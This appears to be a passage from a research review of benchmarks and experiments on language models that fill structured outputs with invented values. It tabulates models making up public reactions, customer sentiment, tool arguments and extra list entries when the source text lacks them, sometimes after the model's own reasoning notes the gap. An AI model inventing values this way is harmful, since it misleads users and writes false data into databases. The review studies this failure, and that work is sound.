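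Mistral Small, with a prompt that encouraged it to select evidence broadly, returned nothing for 35 passages. Even if all 35 were among the 53 passages without evidence, it still returned text for the other 18, so its false-positive rate was at least 34%.

The best system overall was a much smaller model that Recski and colleagues had trained on about 21,000 examples, roughly 11,000 of which had no evidence to extract. It returned nothing for 60 passages, but only 53 lacked evidence, so it must have missed at least 7 of the 47 that had some, or 15%. Of the words it returned, 65% were in the marked text, compared with 34% for Mistral Small. But it found only 45% of the marked words, while Mistral Small found 73%.

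With an ordinary extraction prompt, Mistral's precision was 40% and its recall 56%, so asking for broader evidence brought in more of both the right and the wrong text. One query was for the number of training examples after downsampling (discarding some of the data) in hate speech detection. One retrieved passage described a hate speech dataset in detail but never mentioned downsampling. Mistral correctly returned nothing with the ordinary prompt, while four other systems returned text about merged labels or dataset sizes.

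The benchmark is small, and Recski and colleagues labelled it themselves, a task they describe as difficult and subjective. A passage they considered irrelevant might still be useful to someone who typed the query.

### Medical reports

Hart and Bergamaschi (2026), in *Agent-based large language model system for extracting structured data*, tested how well seven language models could fill in a standard form from breast cancer pathology reports. The form's fields included the tumour's site and its distance from the edge of the removed tissue. In one test on 864 artificial cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 21 false positives.

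That seems to be an error rate of 2.4% across all cases, but only 419 of them lacked the value, so the false-positive rate would be 5.0%. The other reported figures imply a lower rate. The specificity (the share of absent-item cases the model handled correctly) is 99.5%, which would mean about 2 false positives, while the precision would mean about 5. The false-positive rate is low, but these figures leave it between 0.5% and 5%.

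It also isn't clear that their false positives are values returned for absent items. In the one example they print, the report's entry for glandular differentiation says only "Tumor is malignant". The gold label is "Score 3", but the model returned "Cannot be determined", which is close to an empty answer and seems better than the label.

For a more realistic test, experts annotated 90 actual reports. They recorded 6,651 values, about 74 per report, using a scheme with 229 fields. They did not record which of the remaining fields were absent, so Hart and Bergamaschi could not calculate a false-positive rate, and a model would lose no points for filling in every absent field. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 87.7% of the recorded values right and Llama 3.3 70B got 61.8%. These scores don't separate empty answers from wrong values, so they don't provide a miss rate either.

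In a larger study, *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by asking 46 models a simpler question, whether a patient had each of 29 conditions according to a hospital note. Two annotators had labelled every condition as present or absent in each of the 380 notes. A condition was present in 15.1% of the note-condition pairs. The false-positive rate can be calculated from that share and the published precision and recall, as for the contracts, and the miss rate is one minus recall.

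| Model | Miss rate | False-positive rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24% | 11% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24% | 6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 33% | 3% |
| GPT-4 | 39% | 2% |
| Qwen 2 0.5B | 99% | 1% |

The two smallest models are the same size and come from the same developer, but one almost always answered "yes" and the other almost always "no". Neither seems to have made much use of the notes, so their false-positive rates of 100% and 1% reflect opposite default answers rather than a real difference in skill. The stronger models' errors were mostly misses. Mukherjee and colleagues found that larger and newer models had improved mainly in precision, which is consistent with a shift away from false positives.

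This is good evidence that capable models can report that something is absent, but the task is easier than extraction in one respect, because "no" is one of two expected answers and a model that answers "yes" doesn't have to produce a value. Some misses also have little to do with a preference for "no", because the model has to infer certain conditions from a drug or a laboratory result. Both this study and *ContractEval* tested Llama 3.1 8B. Its miss rates were similar (24% here and 21% on contracts), but its false-positive rate was 11% here and 20% on contracts. The lower false-positive rate here is consistent with yes/no questions making an empty answer easier, but the documents and items differ too.

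### Product pages

Online shops use extraction to turn a seller's description into searchable attributes such as brand, colour and size. Sellers leave many attributes out, so product pages should be useful for studying empty answers. Researchers on this task tend to offer a null option and treat false positives as a separate error, but they seldom publish the false-positive rate.

In *Self-Refinement Strategies for LLM-based Product Attribute Value Extraction*, Brinkmann and Bizer (2025) told GPT-4o to return "n/a" for any attribute it did not find. They sorted its answers into five outcomes, one of which is a value returned where the gold label has none. They computed F1 from four of the outcomes, and the zero-shot prompt scored 68.8 on one dataset and 63.6 on another. The formula leaves out the fifth outcome, a correct "n/a", just as Chinchor and Sundheim left out blanks that matched the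 key. Readers can't tell from F1 alone whether GPT-4o filled in absent attributes or gave wrong values for attributes that were there.

They also asked GPT-4o to check its own answers, again reminding it to use "n/a". On the first dataset, it changed 165 values. Only 19% of the changes corrected a mistake, and 16% replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The rest replaced one wrong answer with another. In one case, GPT-4o correctly extracted "1 Unit" as the pack size of a sunscreen stick, then changed it to "n/a". Self-checking can evidently introduce unnecessary empty answers as well as remove filler.

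The closest thing to a false-positive rate for products comes from *SynthAVE* (2026), in which a panel of language models judged whether a product's text supported a value that a model had already generated. For example, one generated value was that a wall clock had no alarm. The text didn't mention an alarm, so the right verdict was "unknown", but the panel marked the value as correct. Such unsupported approvals ranged from 1.4% in German to 2.5% in Italian. These figures are low, but the panel only had to approve or reject a value, whereas an extraction model has to find one.

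### Whether the empty labels are right

Some of the false positives counted above may be clauses or attributes that the annotators missed. The benchmarks can't show how often this happens, and checking the labels may not either.

In *Beyond Exact Match*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) audited labels from MAVE, a large collection of product pages, by comparing them with answers from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They instructed the models to return null for missing attributes. Of 6,400 answers, 3,172 did not match the label exactly. When Dwivedi and Soni allowed for differences in wording, such as "Queen size" for "Queen", 737 of these counted as correct. They conclude that 23.2% of the apparent errors are noise in the labels. But their looser rule still counts any value as wrong if the label is empty, so the audit could not find attributes that the annotators had overlooked.

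Labels can also be wrong in the other direction, with filler recorded as the right answer. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026) built *ExtractBench*, a benchmark of 370 business documents, at LlamaIndex, whose own extraction product came first in the results. They describe inventing a value for a blank field as the characteristic failure on densely packed forms. Their main score gives credit for a correct null but doesn't distinguish an invented value from a missed one. An unrelated benchmark, also called *ExtractBench* (2026), does distinguish them, on the grounds that an invented value puts false information into a database, while a missed value leaves true information out.

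For ordinary digital documents, Zhang and colleagues ran several extraction systems and provisionally accepted any answer that all of them gave, including null. Reviewers settled the disagreements. If every system copied the same neighbouring entry into a blank field, that entry could become the gold label, and a model that correctly returned null would be marked wrong. Zhang and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing systems from different families, because related systems tend to make the same mistakes. For 169 scanned forms, they also had a person check every field, including the blank ones.

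## Forms filled in from inputs that hold no answer

Doubtful labels make it hard to tell how many of the false positives on contracts and product pages are real. Usman avoided this problem in the PhantomFill experiment by writing inputs that lack the answer. One set has 40 social-media posts on subjects such as health claims, city policy and parenting. Each post comes with counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the text of any reply. The other set has 20 customer-support tickets, which give details such as call length, priority and the number of earlier contacts. In place of the customer's words, each ticket has a note that the call audio was not transcribed.

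### One question in three formats

Thirteen models answered the same question about the same inputs in three formats. The first was two to four sentences of prose. The second was a JSON form with a null option in every field, which was "insufficient_evidence" for fields with a fixed list of choices and null for text and lists. The third was a form with no null option. For the posts, it required a sentiment from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative reaction.

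A program scored the forms by checking whether the fields held actual values. Usman used a language model to judge the prose answers. A second judge model from a different family agreed with it on 93% of them. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement, so the prose figures are less certain than those for the forms.

The table gives the share of trials in which each model made up a public reaction to a post. Each figure comes from 40 trials, except for Opus, which had 53 trials for each of the two forms.

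| Model | Prose | Form with null option | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% (refused in 39 of 53 trials) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% (refused in all 40 trials) |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

Usman concludes that "the form itself causes hallucination". This is hard to dispute for GPT-5.5, but no other model changed nearly as much. Eleven of the thirteen made up a reaction in more than half of their prose trials, before they saw any form, so the format can't be the main cause of their errors. Among the other models, Gemma 4 e4B, a small open-weight model from Google, had the largest increase, from 65% in prose to 100% with required fields.

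### What the required fields measure

If a form has no null option, a model can only fill it in or break the format. A 100% fill rate on such a form therefore partly measures format compliance, which makes it a poor measure of the model's tendency to return non-empty output. Developers train models heavily to comply with schemas, and Usman suggests this is why models fill in the form instead of breaking the format. The rate still matters to anyone whose schema lacks a null option, because the false values end up in the database whatever their cause.

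Haiku is the clearest example of this problem. With required fields, it refused every time and so made up nothing. When the form offered a null option, it stopped refusing and made up a reaction in 58% of trials. It also made up reactions in more than half of the trials in the third format. Judged by the required fields alone, Haiku would be the most reliable of the thirteen models.

The form with a null option is a fairer test because it lets a model follow the format and still give an empty answer. GPT-5.5 showed no sign of making up reactions here, and Opus showed very little. Sonnet made one up in 90% of trials, and seven of the nine open-weight models did so in at least 98%. Each figure comes from only 40 trials, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 77% to 96% for Sonnet and from 0% to 9% for GPT-5.5. The gap between those two models is far too large to be chance, but the difference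 between Haiku's 55% and 58% could easily be.

Gemma 4 26B used the null option in 40% of trials, so Usman's claim that all nine open-weight models ignore it is slightly too strong. That model's rate of made-up reactions fell from 88% in prose to 60% with the form. For the smaller Gemma 4 e4B, the rate rose from 65% to 92%, even though the form let it leave every field empty. A form with a null option can therefore produce more or fewer false answers than prose, even within one model family.

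Model size doesn't explain the pattern either. Haiku, the smallest of the three Claude models, and Opus, the largest, both mostly refused to fill in the required form, while Sonnet usually filled it in. Usman infers that this resistance comes from training. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test this because it compared finished models without varying their training.

### Refusing by breaking the format

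A refusal in prose avoids false values but breaks the output. In the main experiment, only GPT-5.5 with the null option produced no false reactions and no broken output.

On the support tickets, Opus returned valid JSON of its own design instead of the requested form, with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. This still breaks the schema, but a developer can write a few lines of code to recognise it. Usman proposes this kind of response as a target for training.

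None of these refusals would be possible if the software enforced the schema. Usman asked the commercial models to follow the schema, using the developers' command-line tools, and enforced it through constrained decoding only with open-weight models. We therefore don't know what Haiku would enter in the fields if it could not reply in prose.

Five open-weight models completed the constrained version: Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4 14B. They made up a reaction in 98–100% of trials without a null option and in 100% of trials with one. None ever used the null option for the sentiment, the themes or the representative reaction.

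The models did use "insufficient_evidence" 12 times for a fourth field, the level of controversy. A typical output gave the sentiment as "positive", listed three themes, quoted a reaction that nobody had written, and marked the controversy as "insufficient_evidence". Usman takes this as evidence that the models detect the option and use it only where it doesn't replace an answer.

The evidence for that is thin. Qwen2.5 7B accounts for nine of the 12 cases and Llama 3.1 8B for the other three, so three of the five models never used the option. The difference between fields also has a simpler explanation. Twelve thousand likes suggest that people approved of a post, but they are weak evidence of how much people disagreed, so a model might treat the sentiment as answerable and the controversy as unknown.

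The constrained test also had little room to show an effect, because the same five models had already made up a reaction in 98–100% of trials with an ordinary prompt and a null option. The one open-weight model that had often used the null option, Gemma 4 26B, was too large for the hardware. For the five models tested, the results do rule out the explanation that they fill in the required form only because they overlook the option of refusing in prose. The results don't show whether constrained decoding makes a model more likely to fill in fields it would otherwise leave empty.

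### Fixed choices and free text

The ticket form asked for the customer's sentiment, the main complaints and a representative quote. GPT-5.5 made up nothing when it answered in prose or had a null option, but when the fields were required, it made up something in all 20 trials. A form counts as a failure if any field is made up, and some fields were made up much more often than others.

| Required field | Type | Made up by GPT-5.5 |
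|---|---|---|
| Customer's sentiment | Fixed list of choices | 20 of 20 |
| Main complaints | List with a minimum length | 3 of 20 |
| Representative quote | Free text | 0 of 20 |

In the quote field, GPT-5.5 wrote "no quote available". The sentiment field accepted only fixed choices, so the model picked one, such as "frustrated" for a high-priority ticket with three earlier contacts. Usman concludes that models fabricate when a field can't hold a disclaimer, and counts both fixed choices and lists with a minimum length as such fields. The figures support this for fixed choices but fit less well for the list, where GPT-5.5 avoided making up complaints in 17 of 20 trials. The list's entries are text, so they can hold a disclaimer too.

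This result matters for extraction because the quote is the only field whose value must be copied from the input, and GPT-5.5 produced no false positives for that field even without a null option. The sentiment field requires a judgement. Usman counts any value there as a fabrication, although "frustrated" is a reasonable guess about somebody who has called three times before. But the database will store that guess in the same form as a sentiment that a customer actually expressed. Adding "unknown" to the fixed list would give GPT-5.5 an alternative to guessing, and on this evidence it would use that option.

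The Claude models made up nothing about the tickets in any format. This is surprising for Sonnet, which had made up a public reaction in at least 90% of trials in every format. Usman suggests that safety training may treat inventing one person's words as more harmful than describing a crowd, but adds that a request for a verbatim quote also makes the fabrication more obvious. The tickets also state that the call audio was not transcribed, whereas the posts just come without replies, and this difference could matter as much. Sonnet may hold back when the input says that something is missing, but make things up when the input doesn't mention the gap. Most gaps in real documents are of the second kind, such as a missing deadline in an email that never mentions deadlines.

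As a control, Usman ran the tickets with the transcript included. GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models then filled in every required field correctly in all 20 trials, so the earlier refusals did not reflect a general tendency to refuse forms. This control used the form with required fields, and Usman did not report a miss rate for the form with a null option on inputs that contain the answer. GPT-5.5's 0% on that form could in principle include some overuse of the null option, although its perfect record with the transcripts makes a strong bias unlikely.

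Usman is an independent researcher who worked alone, and the inputs are synthetic, in English and limited to two subjects. They come from templates, so 40 posts probably provide less independent evidence than 40 unrelated documents. The command-line tools may also have added hidden instructions to the prompts. Usman argues that these would reduce fabrication if anything, but instructions written for a coding assistant could just as easily make a model more likely to complete the task. The large differences between formats for GPT-5.5 should hold despite these limitations, but the exact percentages may not apply to invoices or medical records.

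### An instruction that the schema overrides

Developers often try to prevent made-up values by forbidding them in the prompt. Usman tested an instruction not to infer sentiment and to say explicitly when there was no data on reactions. In an earlier version of the task, with prose output, this instruction cut the rate of made-up reactions from 39% to 4%.

With required fields, the instruction made no difference for four of the six models tested, including GPT-5.5, which still made up a reaction every time. Opus avoided making one up with or without the instruction. Phi-4's fabrication rate fell from 100% to 0% because it returned null in every field, even though the schema did not allow it. Each model had only ten trials here, so ten fabrications out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as about 72%.

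These four models followed the schema over the instruction, whereas Barali and Paudel's scoring rule gives the instruction priority. The conflict is artificial in that no output could satisfy both. A developer would probably care more about how models behave when given both the instruction and a null option, but Usman doesn't report that combination. There is some reason to expect that adding the instruction would help, at least for Phi-4. It used the null option in only 2% of trials when the schema merely allowed it, but returned nulls throughout when told not to guess.

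### Writing the empty answer as "None" or as []

Usman's fields used two forms of null option, a phrase for fixed choices and null for text and lists, so the differences between fields could come partly from the option's wording. In *Prompting as Probing*, Alivanistos, Báez Santamaría and colleagues (2022) directly compared two ways of writing an empty answer.

Researchers asked GPT-3 for facts to fill a database, such as which countries border a given country. Fiji borders no other country, so the correct answer for it is an empty set. Each prompt contained four worked examples, including at least one with an empty answer, written either as an empty list, [], or as a list containing the word "None". Five of the 12 kinds of fact could have empty answers, and the researchers tested each kind on 50 subjects.

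| Kind of fact | Precision with [] | Precision with "None" | Recall with [] | Recall with "None" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent company | 58.7% | 76.7% | 60.0% | 78.0% |
| Cause of death | 56.0% | 60.0% | 55.0% | 59.0% |
| Instrument played | 54.7% | 60.0% | 50.8% | 56.1% |
| Bordering countries | 86.5% | 82.6% | 73.3% | 71.9% |
| Place of death | 82.0% | 78.0% | 82.0% | 78.0% |

"None" did better for three kinds of fact and [] for two. Alivanistos and colleagues suggest that an explicit "None" encourages the model to leave out answers it is unsure of. That fits the parent companies, where most of the correct answers are empty and both precision and recall rose by 18 points. The other differences are small. With 50 subjects, a change of four points can come from two of them. Averaged over the five rows, precision rises from 67.6% to 71.5% and recall from 64.2% to 68.6%. (The averages printed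 in the paper show gains of only about one point and don't match its own rows.)

GPT-3 had no text to read in this test and answered from memory, so an empty answer meant that no such fact existed, rather than that a document didn't mention it. The prompts also contained examples, so they weren't zero-shot. The result is a reason to try more than one notation when testing an extraction prompt, but it doesn't show which notation is better for extraction.

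### Tool calls with a missing argument

Models also fill in forms when they use software tools. To look up the weather, for example, a model writes a *tool call*, a short structured request that names the tool and supplies its *arguments*, such as a city. This is a kind of extraction, with the user's message as the text and the arguments as the requested items. If the user just asks "What's the weather?", the message contains no city. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Tool use with Claude* warns that Claude might then fill in New York. It says Opus is much more likely to notice that an argument is missing and ask for it, while Sonnet may infer a value. The two models differed in the same way on the social-media posts.

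The schema for a tool often has no null option for such an argument. In OpenAI's example of a weather tool, the temperature unit can be null but the location cannot. Unlike the models in the constrained-decoding test, a model with a tool can usually skip the call and ask the user a question such as "Which city?", which serves as the empty answer.

In *System 1 agents*, Tzanis and Klontzas (2026) measured how often models invent missing values. They wrote 174 requests for medical-imaging and biomedical tools, each missing at least one required value. They gave these requests to nine open-weight models with no further instructions, once with step-by-step reasoning on and once with it off. The table, calculated from the published counts, shows how often each model called a tool with an invented value for the missing argument.

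| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 62% | 31% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 57% | 9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 56% | 16% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B | 52% | 9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 49% | 11% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28% | 18% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B | 20% | 0% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B (lowest setting for "off") | 11% | 19% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 7% | 0% |

These figures cover only invented filler. The models also sometimes fill the empty slot with another value from the request (copied filler). Nemotron 74B did this in a further 27% of requests with reasoning off.

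Reasoning reduced invention in eight of the nine models, often by a lot. With reasoning on, Gemma 4 E4B and Nemotron E4B had invention rates of 0%, but this was partly because they tended not to call tools at all. Gemma made no call for 24.3% of the requests that contained everything it needed, and Nemotron made none for 36.5%. Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning off was better at distinguishing complete requests from incomplete ones. It made no call for only 0.7% of the complete requests, while the published totals imply that it made none for about 60% of the incomplete ones. It still filled the missing argument with invented or copied filler in 36% of the incomplete requests.

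Tzanis and Klontzas report that the models handled at most 5.7% of the incomplete requests correctly. This figure is misleading because they counted a response as correct only if it called the right tool and left the missing argument blank, so a model that asked the user for the value was marked wrong.

Their own system breaks a tool call into multiple-choice questions. For each argument, a model trained to answer such questions picks either a value written in the request or schema, or "not specified". With six different models, the system identified exactly what was missing in 86–94% of the 174 incomplete requests. It filled the gap in only two to six of them, always with copied filler, because it can only copy. One of these models, pplx-decider-27b, which is built on Qwen3.5-27B, filled the gap in three requests, compared with 63 for the ordinary Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning off. The comparison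 can't separate the effect of the extra training from that of the multiple-choice format, but it suggests that a model of this size can readily detect the gap.

Commercial models also vary in how often they ask about missing information. In *Calibration is the Bottleneck*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) used 200 conversations from a standard test of tool use in which the user leaves out a required value and supplies it in a later message. GPT-5 asked a question at some point in 97.5% of the conversations, Gemini 3 Pro in 85.0% and the newer GPT-5.4 in 44.0%. These figures may overstate how often the models asked for the missing value, since a question about something else would also count. Models that didn't ask didn't necessarily invent a value, but in one printed example a model filled the gap with the placeholder "my_token".

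The lowest rates came from open-weight models trained specifically to call tools. Hammer-2.1-7B asked for the missing value in 0.5% of conversations and xLAM-2-70b in 8.5%. Yet xLAM-2-70b had the highest overall accuracy of the models tested, at 77.5%. The test compares the simulated system's state with the correct state, but skips this check on the turn where the value is missing. A model can therefore make a call with an invented value, repeat the call correctly once the user supplies the real one, and still pass.

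## Lists with a stated length and documents with too few items

A list can hold any number of entries, so a model can return an empty one when a document contains nothing of the requested kind. This gets harder when the developer states how many entries the list should have. Barali and Paudel tested what models do when a document holds fewer items than the prompt or schema asks for. The email with one request, for which Qwen3.5-9B padded the list with "Thanks, Alan", comes from their experiment.

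### One document, eight requests

Their 558 documents are short extracts from meeting transcripts, emails, receipts, job ads, medical case reports, product reviews, Wikipedia and novels. The models had to list, for example, the action items from a meeting or the drugs a patient took. Each document contains zero to six such items. Eight open-weight models, with 0.8 to 32 billion parameters, ran on a single GPU, and six more ran on hosted services as a reference. Before the main run, Barali and Paudel publicly registered their plan, including the five comparisons that would count as the main tests, so they could not choose the most striking ones afterwards.

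Each prompt consisted of an instruction such as "List all the requests", a schema and the document. One condition stated no count, and the other seven stated a count of one, three or five in the ways listed in the table below. A *shown* minimum appears in the schema, but the model can still return a shorter list. An *enforced* minimum uses the same prompt, but constrained decoding prevents the model from ending the list before it reaches the minimum.

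The main measure is how much longer a model's list for the same document becomes when a count is stated. Suppose an email contains one request, and a model returns two entries when no count is stated and three when the schema shows a minimum of three. The second list has two extra entries, but the minimum accounts for only one of them. Subtracting the first length from the second removes the errors the model makes without a stated count, along with differences between documents and between models. The result also depends less on the gold labels, because the true count is used only to identify documents with too few items.

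### Documents with nothing to list

The clearest test uses the 105 documents that contain no items. For these, the table gives the false-positive rate when the stated count was one, which is the share of outputs with at least one entry. Placeholders such as "N/A" or "none found" don't count as entries.

| Condition | What it adds | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| No count | Nothing | 34.9% |
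| "Up to" in prose | An instruction such as "Extract up to 1 request" | 43.7% |
| "Exactly" in prose | An instruction such as "Extract exactly 1 request" | 46.5% |
| Shown maximum | A schema that allows at most one entry | 33.9% |
| Shown minimum | A schema that asks for at least one entry | 42.3% |
| "Fewer is fine" | A shown minimum and a line accepting fewer items | 31.8% |
| Enforced minimum | A minimum that the decoder enforces | 82.4% |
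| N/A option | An enforced minimum, with "N/A" allowed | 30.0% |

When the prompt didn't state a count, about two thirds of the outputs were empty, even though the prompt never mentioned that there might be nothing to find. The false-positive rate was therefore about one third, much lower than the 96.9% for Qwen2.5-14B on pairs of scientific terms. An empty list may be easier to return than a "no relation" label, but the models are also newer and the items more concrete.

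The 34.9% is probably a little too low, because Barali and Paudel counted unreadable outputs as empty. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, often wrote its answer inside a copy of the schema, where their program did not search. Among all documents with too few items, 6.9% of the outputs with no count were unreadable, nearly all from this model. If the share was similar for the empty documents, and every unreadable output contained an entry, the false-positive rate would be about 42%, and most outputs would still be empty.

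Barali and Paudel found that the minimums in real schemas were almost always one, and only 0.3% of the schemas required two or more entries in a list of texts or objects. Showing models a minimum of one raised the false-positive rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, but by 20.0 points for gpt-oss-20b and 15.2 for Gemma 4 31B.

Enforcing the stated length had a far larger effect. Even then, the models could avoid a false entry because the entries were text and could say "none found", as GPT-5.5's did when a support form required a customer quote. The models seldom did this until the prompt included an instruction to use "N/A" if the information was unavailable. With that instruction and a schema that allowed "N/A", the rate fell from 82.4% to 30.0%.

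Usman did not report this combination of an instruction and a null option. In Usman's experiments, the models that ignored the null option under constrained decoding had no instruction to use it, but the models and the task also differ, so the instruction may not be the whole explanation.

A request for "up to" one item permits an empty list, yet it produced slightly more false positives than a schema that specifies at least one. The wording replaced "List all the requests", so the change of instruction may be partly responsible. Stating a maximum in the instruction can evidently increase false positives, although the same maximum in a schema had almost no effect.

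### Documents with some items, but too few

The models were asked to list items from documents that contained fewer than three or five. Even when the prompt stated no count, 34.5% of the lists were too long. Showing the models a minimum of three or five raised this to 55.4%, and enforcing the minimum raised it to 90.1%. One receipt had a single purchase, an almond chocolate cream cheese. When shown a minimum of three, Qwen3.5-9B listed the purchase, "SUB TOTAL" and "GRAND TOTAL".

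The increase with a stated minimum ranged from 6.5 to 31.2 points across all nine sets of documents. On average, the minimum added 0.62 entries per list. Raising it from three to five on the same documents added another 0.61, or about 0.3 for each extra entry required, so the models moved towards the stated number but didn't always reach it.

Part of the 34.5% is ordinary extraction error, and some may come from disputable labels, such as when a model splits one request into two entries. In an analysis added after the run, Barali and Paudel therefore kept only the cases where a model had returned exactly the right number of entries when the prompt stated no count. When the prompt stated a minimum, 35.2% of these lists were too long, compared with 5.0% when it stated a maximum, which changes the prompt just as much. This is the clearest evidence that the minimum causes padding, because the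 models had already stopped at the right length without it.

| Condition | Lists that are too long | True items missed |
|---|---|---|
| No count | 34.5% | 17.0% |
| "Up to" in prose | 42.7% | 20.0% |
| "Exactly" in prose | 50.9% | 21.6% |
| Shown maximum | 35.7% | 20.9% |
| Shown minimum | 55.4% | 18.2% |
| "Fewer is fine" | 31.0% | 24.3% |
| Enforced minimum | 90.1% | 8.6% |
| N/A option | 51.0% | 13.6% |

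The last column is the share of true items that no entry matches, unlike the miss rate used elsewhere, which counts whole inputs. Models that were shown a minimum missed about as many true items as before. When the minimum was enforced, they found some more true items but padded nine lists in ten.

Every wording of a count in prose shortened the average list, mostly by trimming very long ones, but more lists ended up too long because short ones grew towards the stated number. Someone who looked only at average length would wrongly conclude that "up to k" had solved the problem. Across all the documents, "up to" did cut the average number of wrong entries per output from 2.40 to 1.59, because it shortened the few very long lists that contained many of them. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the user cares about the number of false entries or the number of documents affected.

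The N/A option worked less well on documents with too few items than on empty ones, leaving 51.0% of lists too long. In requests for three or five items, it removed 0.69 wrong entries for each requested place that the document had no item to fill when the document was empty, and 0.49 when it had some items. It may be harder for a model to report that a document has no more items than to report that it has none. The two smallest models hardly used the option, and 83.0% and 89.6% of their lists were still too long.

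### Telling the model that fewer is fine

The simplest remedy is to add a sentence taken from a real extraction prompt: "If the document contains fewer than k, list all available ones." With this sentence, the share of overlong lists fell slightly below the share when the prompt stated no count, but the models missed more true items (24.3% compared with 17.0%). These figures are averages, and reactions to the sentence varied widely.

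| Model | Too long, no count | Too long, shown minimum | Too long, "fewer is fine" | Items missed, no count | Items missed, "fewer is fine" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 30.9% | 24.9% | 34.0% | 66.7% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 55.1% | 60.4% | 46.9% | 15.1% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.3% | 44.8% | 18.0% | 13.5% | 26.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 23.1% | 60.9% | 42.2% | 5.2% | 7.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14.4% | 62.5% | 16.0% | 8.6% | 7.9% |
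| Olmo 3.1 32B | 42.2% | 57.8% | 18.7% | 11.5% | 34.6% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 50.2% | 67.7% | 32.7% | 6.9% | 17.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 33.9% | 64.2% | 39.3% | 8.6% | 11.4% |

For Gemma, the sentence nearly cancelled the effect of the minimum without making it miss more items. For Olmo, the sentence did much more than cancel that effect. Olmo returned fewer overlong lists than it had with no count, but it missed three times as many true items. That looks like a shift in response bias, similar to what an extra empty demonstration did to GPT-3. For Qwen3.5-27B, the sentence cancelled only about half of the effect.

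Gemma also shows that accuracy on an ordinary prompt does little to prevent overlong lists when the prompt sets a minimum. It returned the fewest overlong lists when the prompt gave no count, but had the largest increase with a minimum. Qwen3.5-0.8B returned fewer overlong lists with a minimum only because 67.4% of its outputs became unreadable and were counted as empty. Across the other seven models, the average share of overlong lists rises from 35.0% with no count to 59.8% with a minimum.

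The hosted models were no more resistant to a minimum. Showing them one raised the share of their lists that were too long from 34.8% to 65.8%. DeepSeek V3.2's lists grew the most, by an average of 2.39 entries. For four of the six models, including Kimi K3 and both DeepSeek models, adding "fewer is fine" did not fully undo the effect.

### Sending a short list back

Developers often use software that checks each output against the schema and tries again if the check fails. One such library, Instructor, usually captures the validation error, adds it to the prompt as feedback and asks the model for a new answer, according to its documentation page *Retry Mechanisms*. This is sensible for an error such as a missing bracket, but a list rejected for having one entry instead of three may have been correct.

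Barali and Paudel did this once for every readable list that was shorter than a shown minimum. The table covers the lists from documents that actually contained too few items.

| Model | Too long before | Too long after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.0% | 69.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 14.0% | 78.3% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 21.5% | 81.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 11.2% | 44.0% |

A list can fall short of the minimum and still be too long, for example if it has two entries and the document has one item. Qwen3.5-9B returned 639 lists that fell short of the minimum. About 64 of these had too many entries before the retry and about 441 did afterwards, so the retry made several hundred more lists too long. Gemma did best, and in 30% of cases its second answer indicated that the list was short.

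The error message repeats the minimum, so the models' compliance is unsurprising. It does harm because the software then records a success. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, studied the same kind of retry with nine OpenAI and Anthropic models, allowing up to three further attempts at each step. On one set of questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 7.96 attempts per three-step run and Claude Opus 4.8 only 3.04, so retries can be frequent. But Verma measured whether the outputs fitted the schema, not whether their content was true, so padded lists would pass. Nobody seems to have measured how often closed models pad a list after a retry. An obvious next step would be to test a message that combines the error with "fewer is fine", which Barali and Paudel did not do.

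### Reasoning that notes the shortfall

Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma 4 31B and Kimi K3 all returned lists that were too long more often when they reasoned before answering. When Qwen3.5-9B was shown a minimum length, 43–47% of its lists were too long with thinking off and 81–83% with thinking on, across three repetitions. For Gemma 4 31B, the share rose slightly, from 61.8% to 66.1%. For Kimi K3, it rose from 91.7% to 97.5% on a smaller set of 60 documents, although its two runs also differed in how randomly the model chose its words. If models padded lists because they failed to notice that the document had run out of items, reasoning should have reduced the padding.

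A search for typical phrases found mentions of the shortfall in the reasoning behind 88–89% of Qwen3.5-9B's padded outputs, 59% of Gemma's and 30% of Kimi K3's. In these cases, the model had detected that there were too few items but returned too many anyway. This fits a non-empty-output tendency better than a failure of detection, at least for Qwen. The figures need some caution because nobody read the reasoning by hand, and they pool every condition that stated a count. If they include the enforced minimum, the model could not have returned a shorter list in some of those cases, only a placeholder.

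Tzanis and Klontzas found the opposite for tool calls, where reasoning made eight of nine models less likely to invent a missing argument. This may be because their prompts had no instruction that favoured filling the gap. A stated minimum does favour filling it, and more reasoning may give the model more opportunity to take that minimum into account. No experiment has tested this explanation.

### Stated counts in other tasks

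The effect of asking for too many items predates schemas. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) gave models the beginning of a list to complete from memory, such as "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings". They chose 95 topics, each with at most 10 correct answers. Pythia-12B, an openly available model without instruction tuning, almost always gave correct facts first, then invented ones, and then repeated itself. Larger models invented more facts and repeated themselves less.

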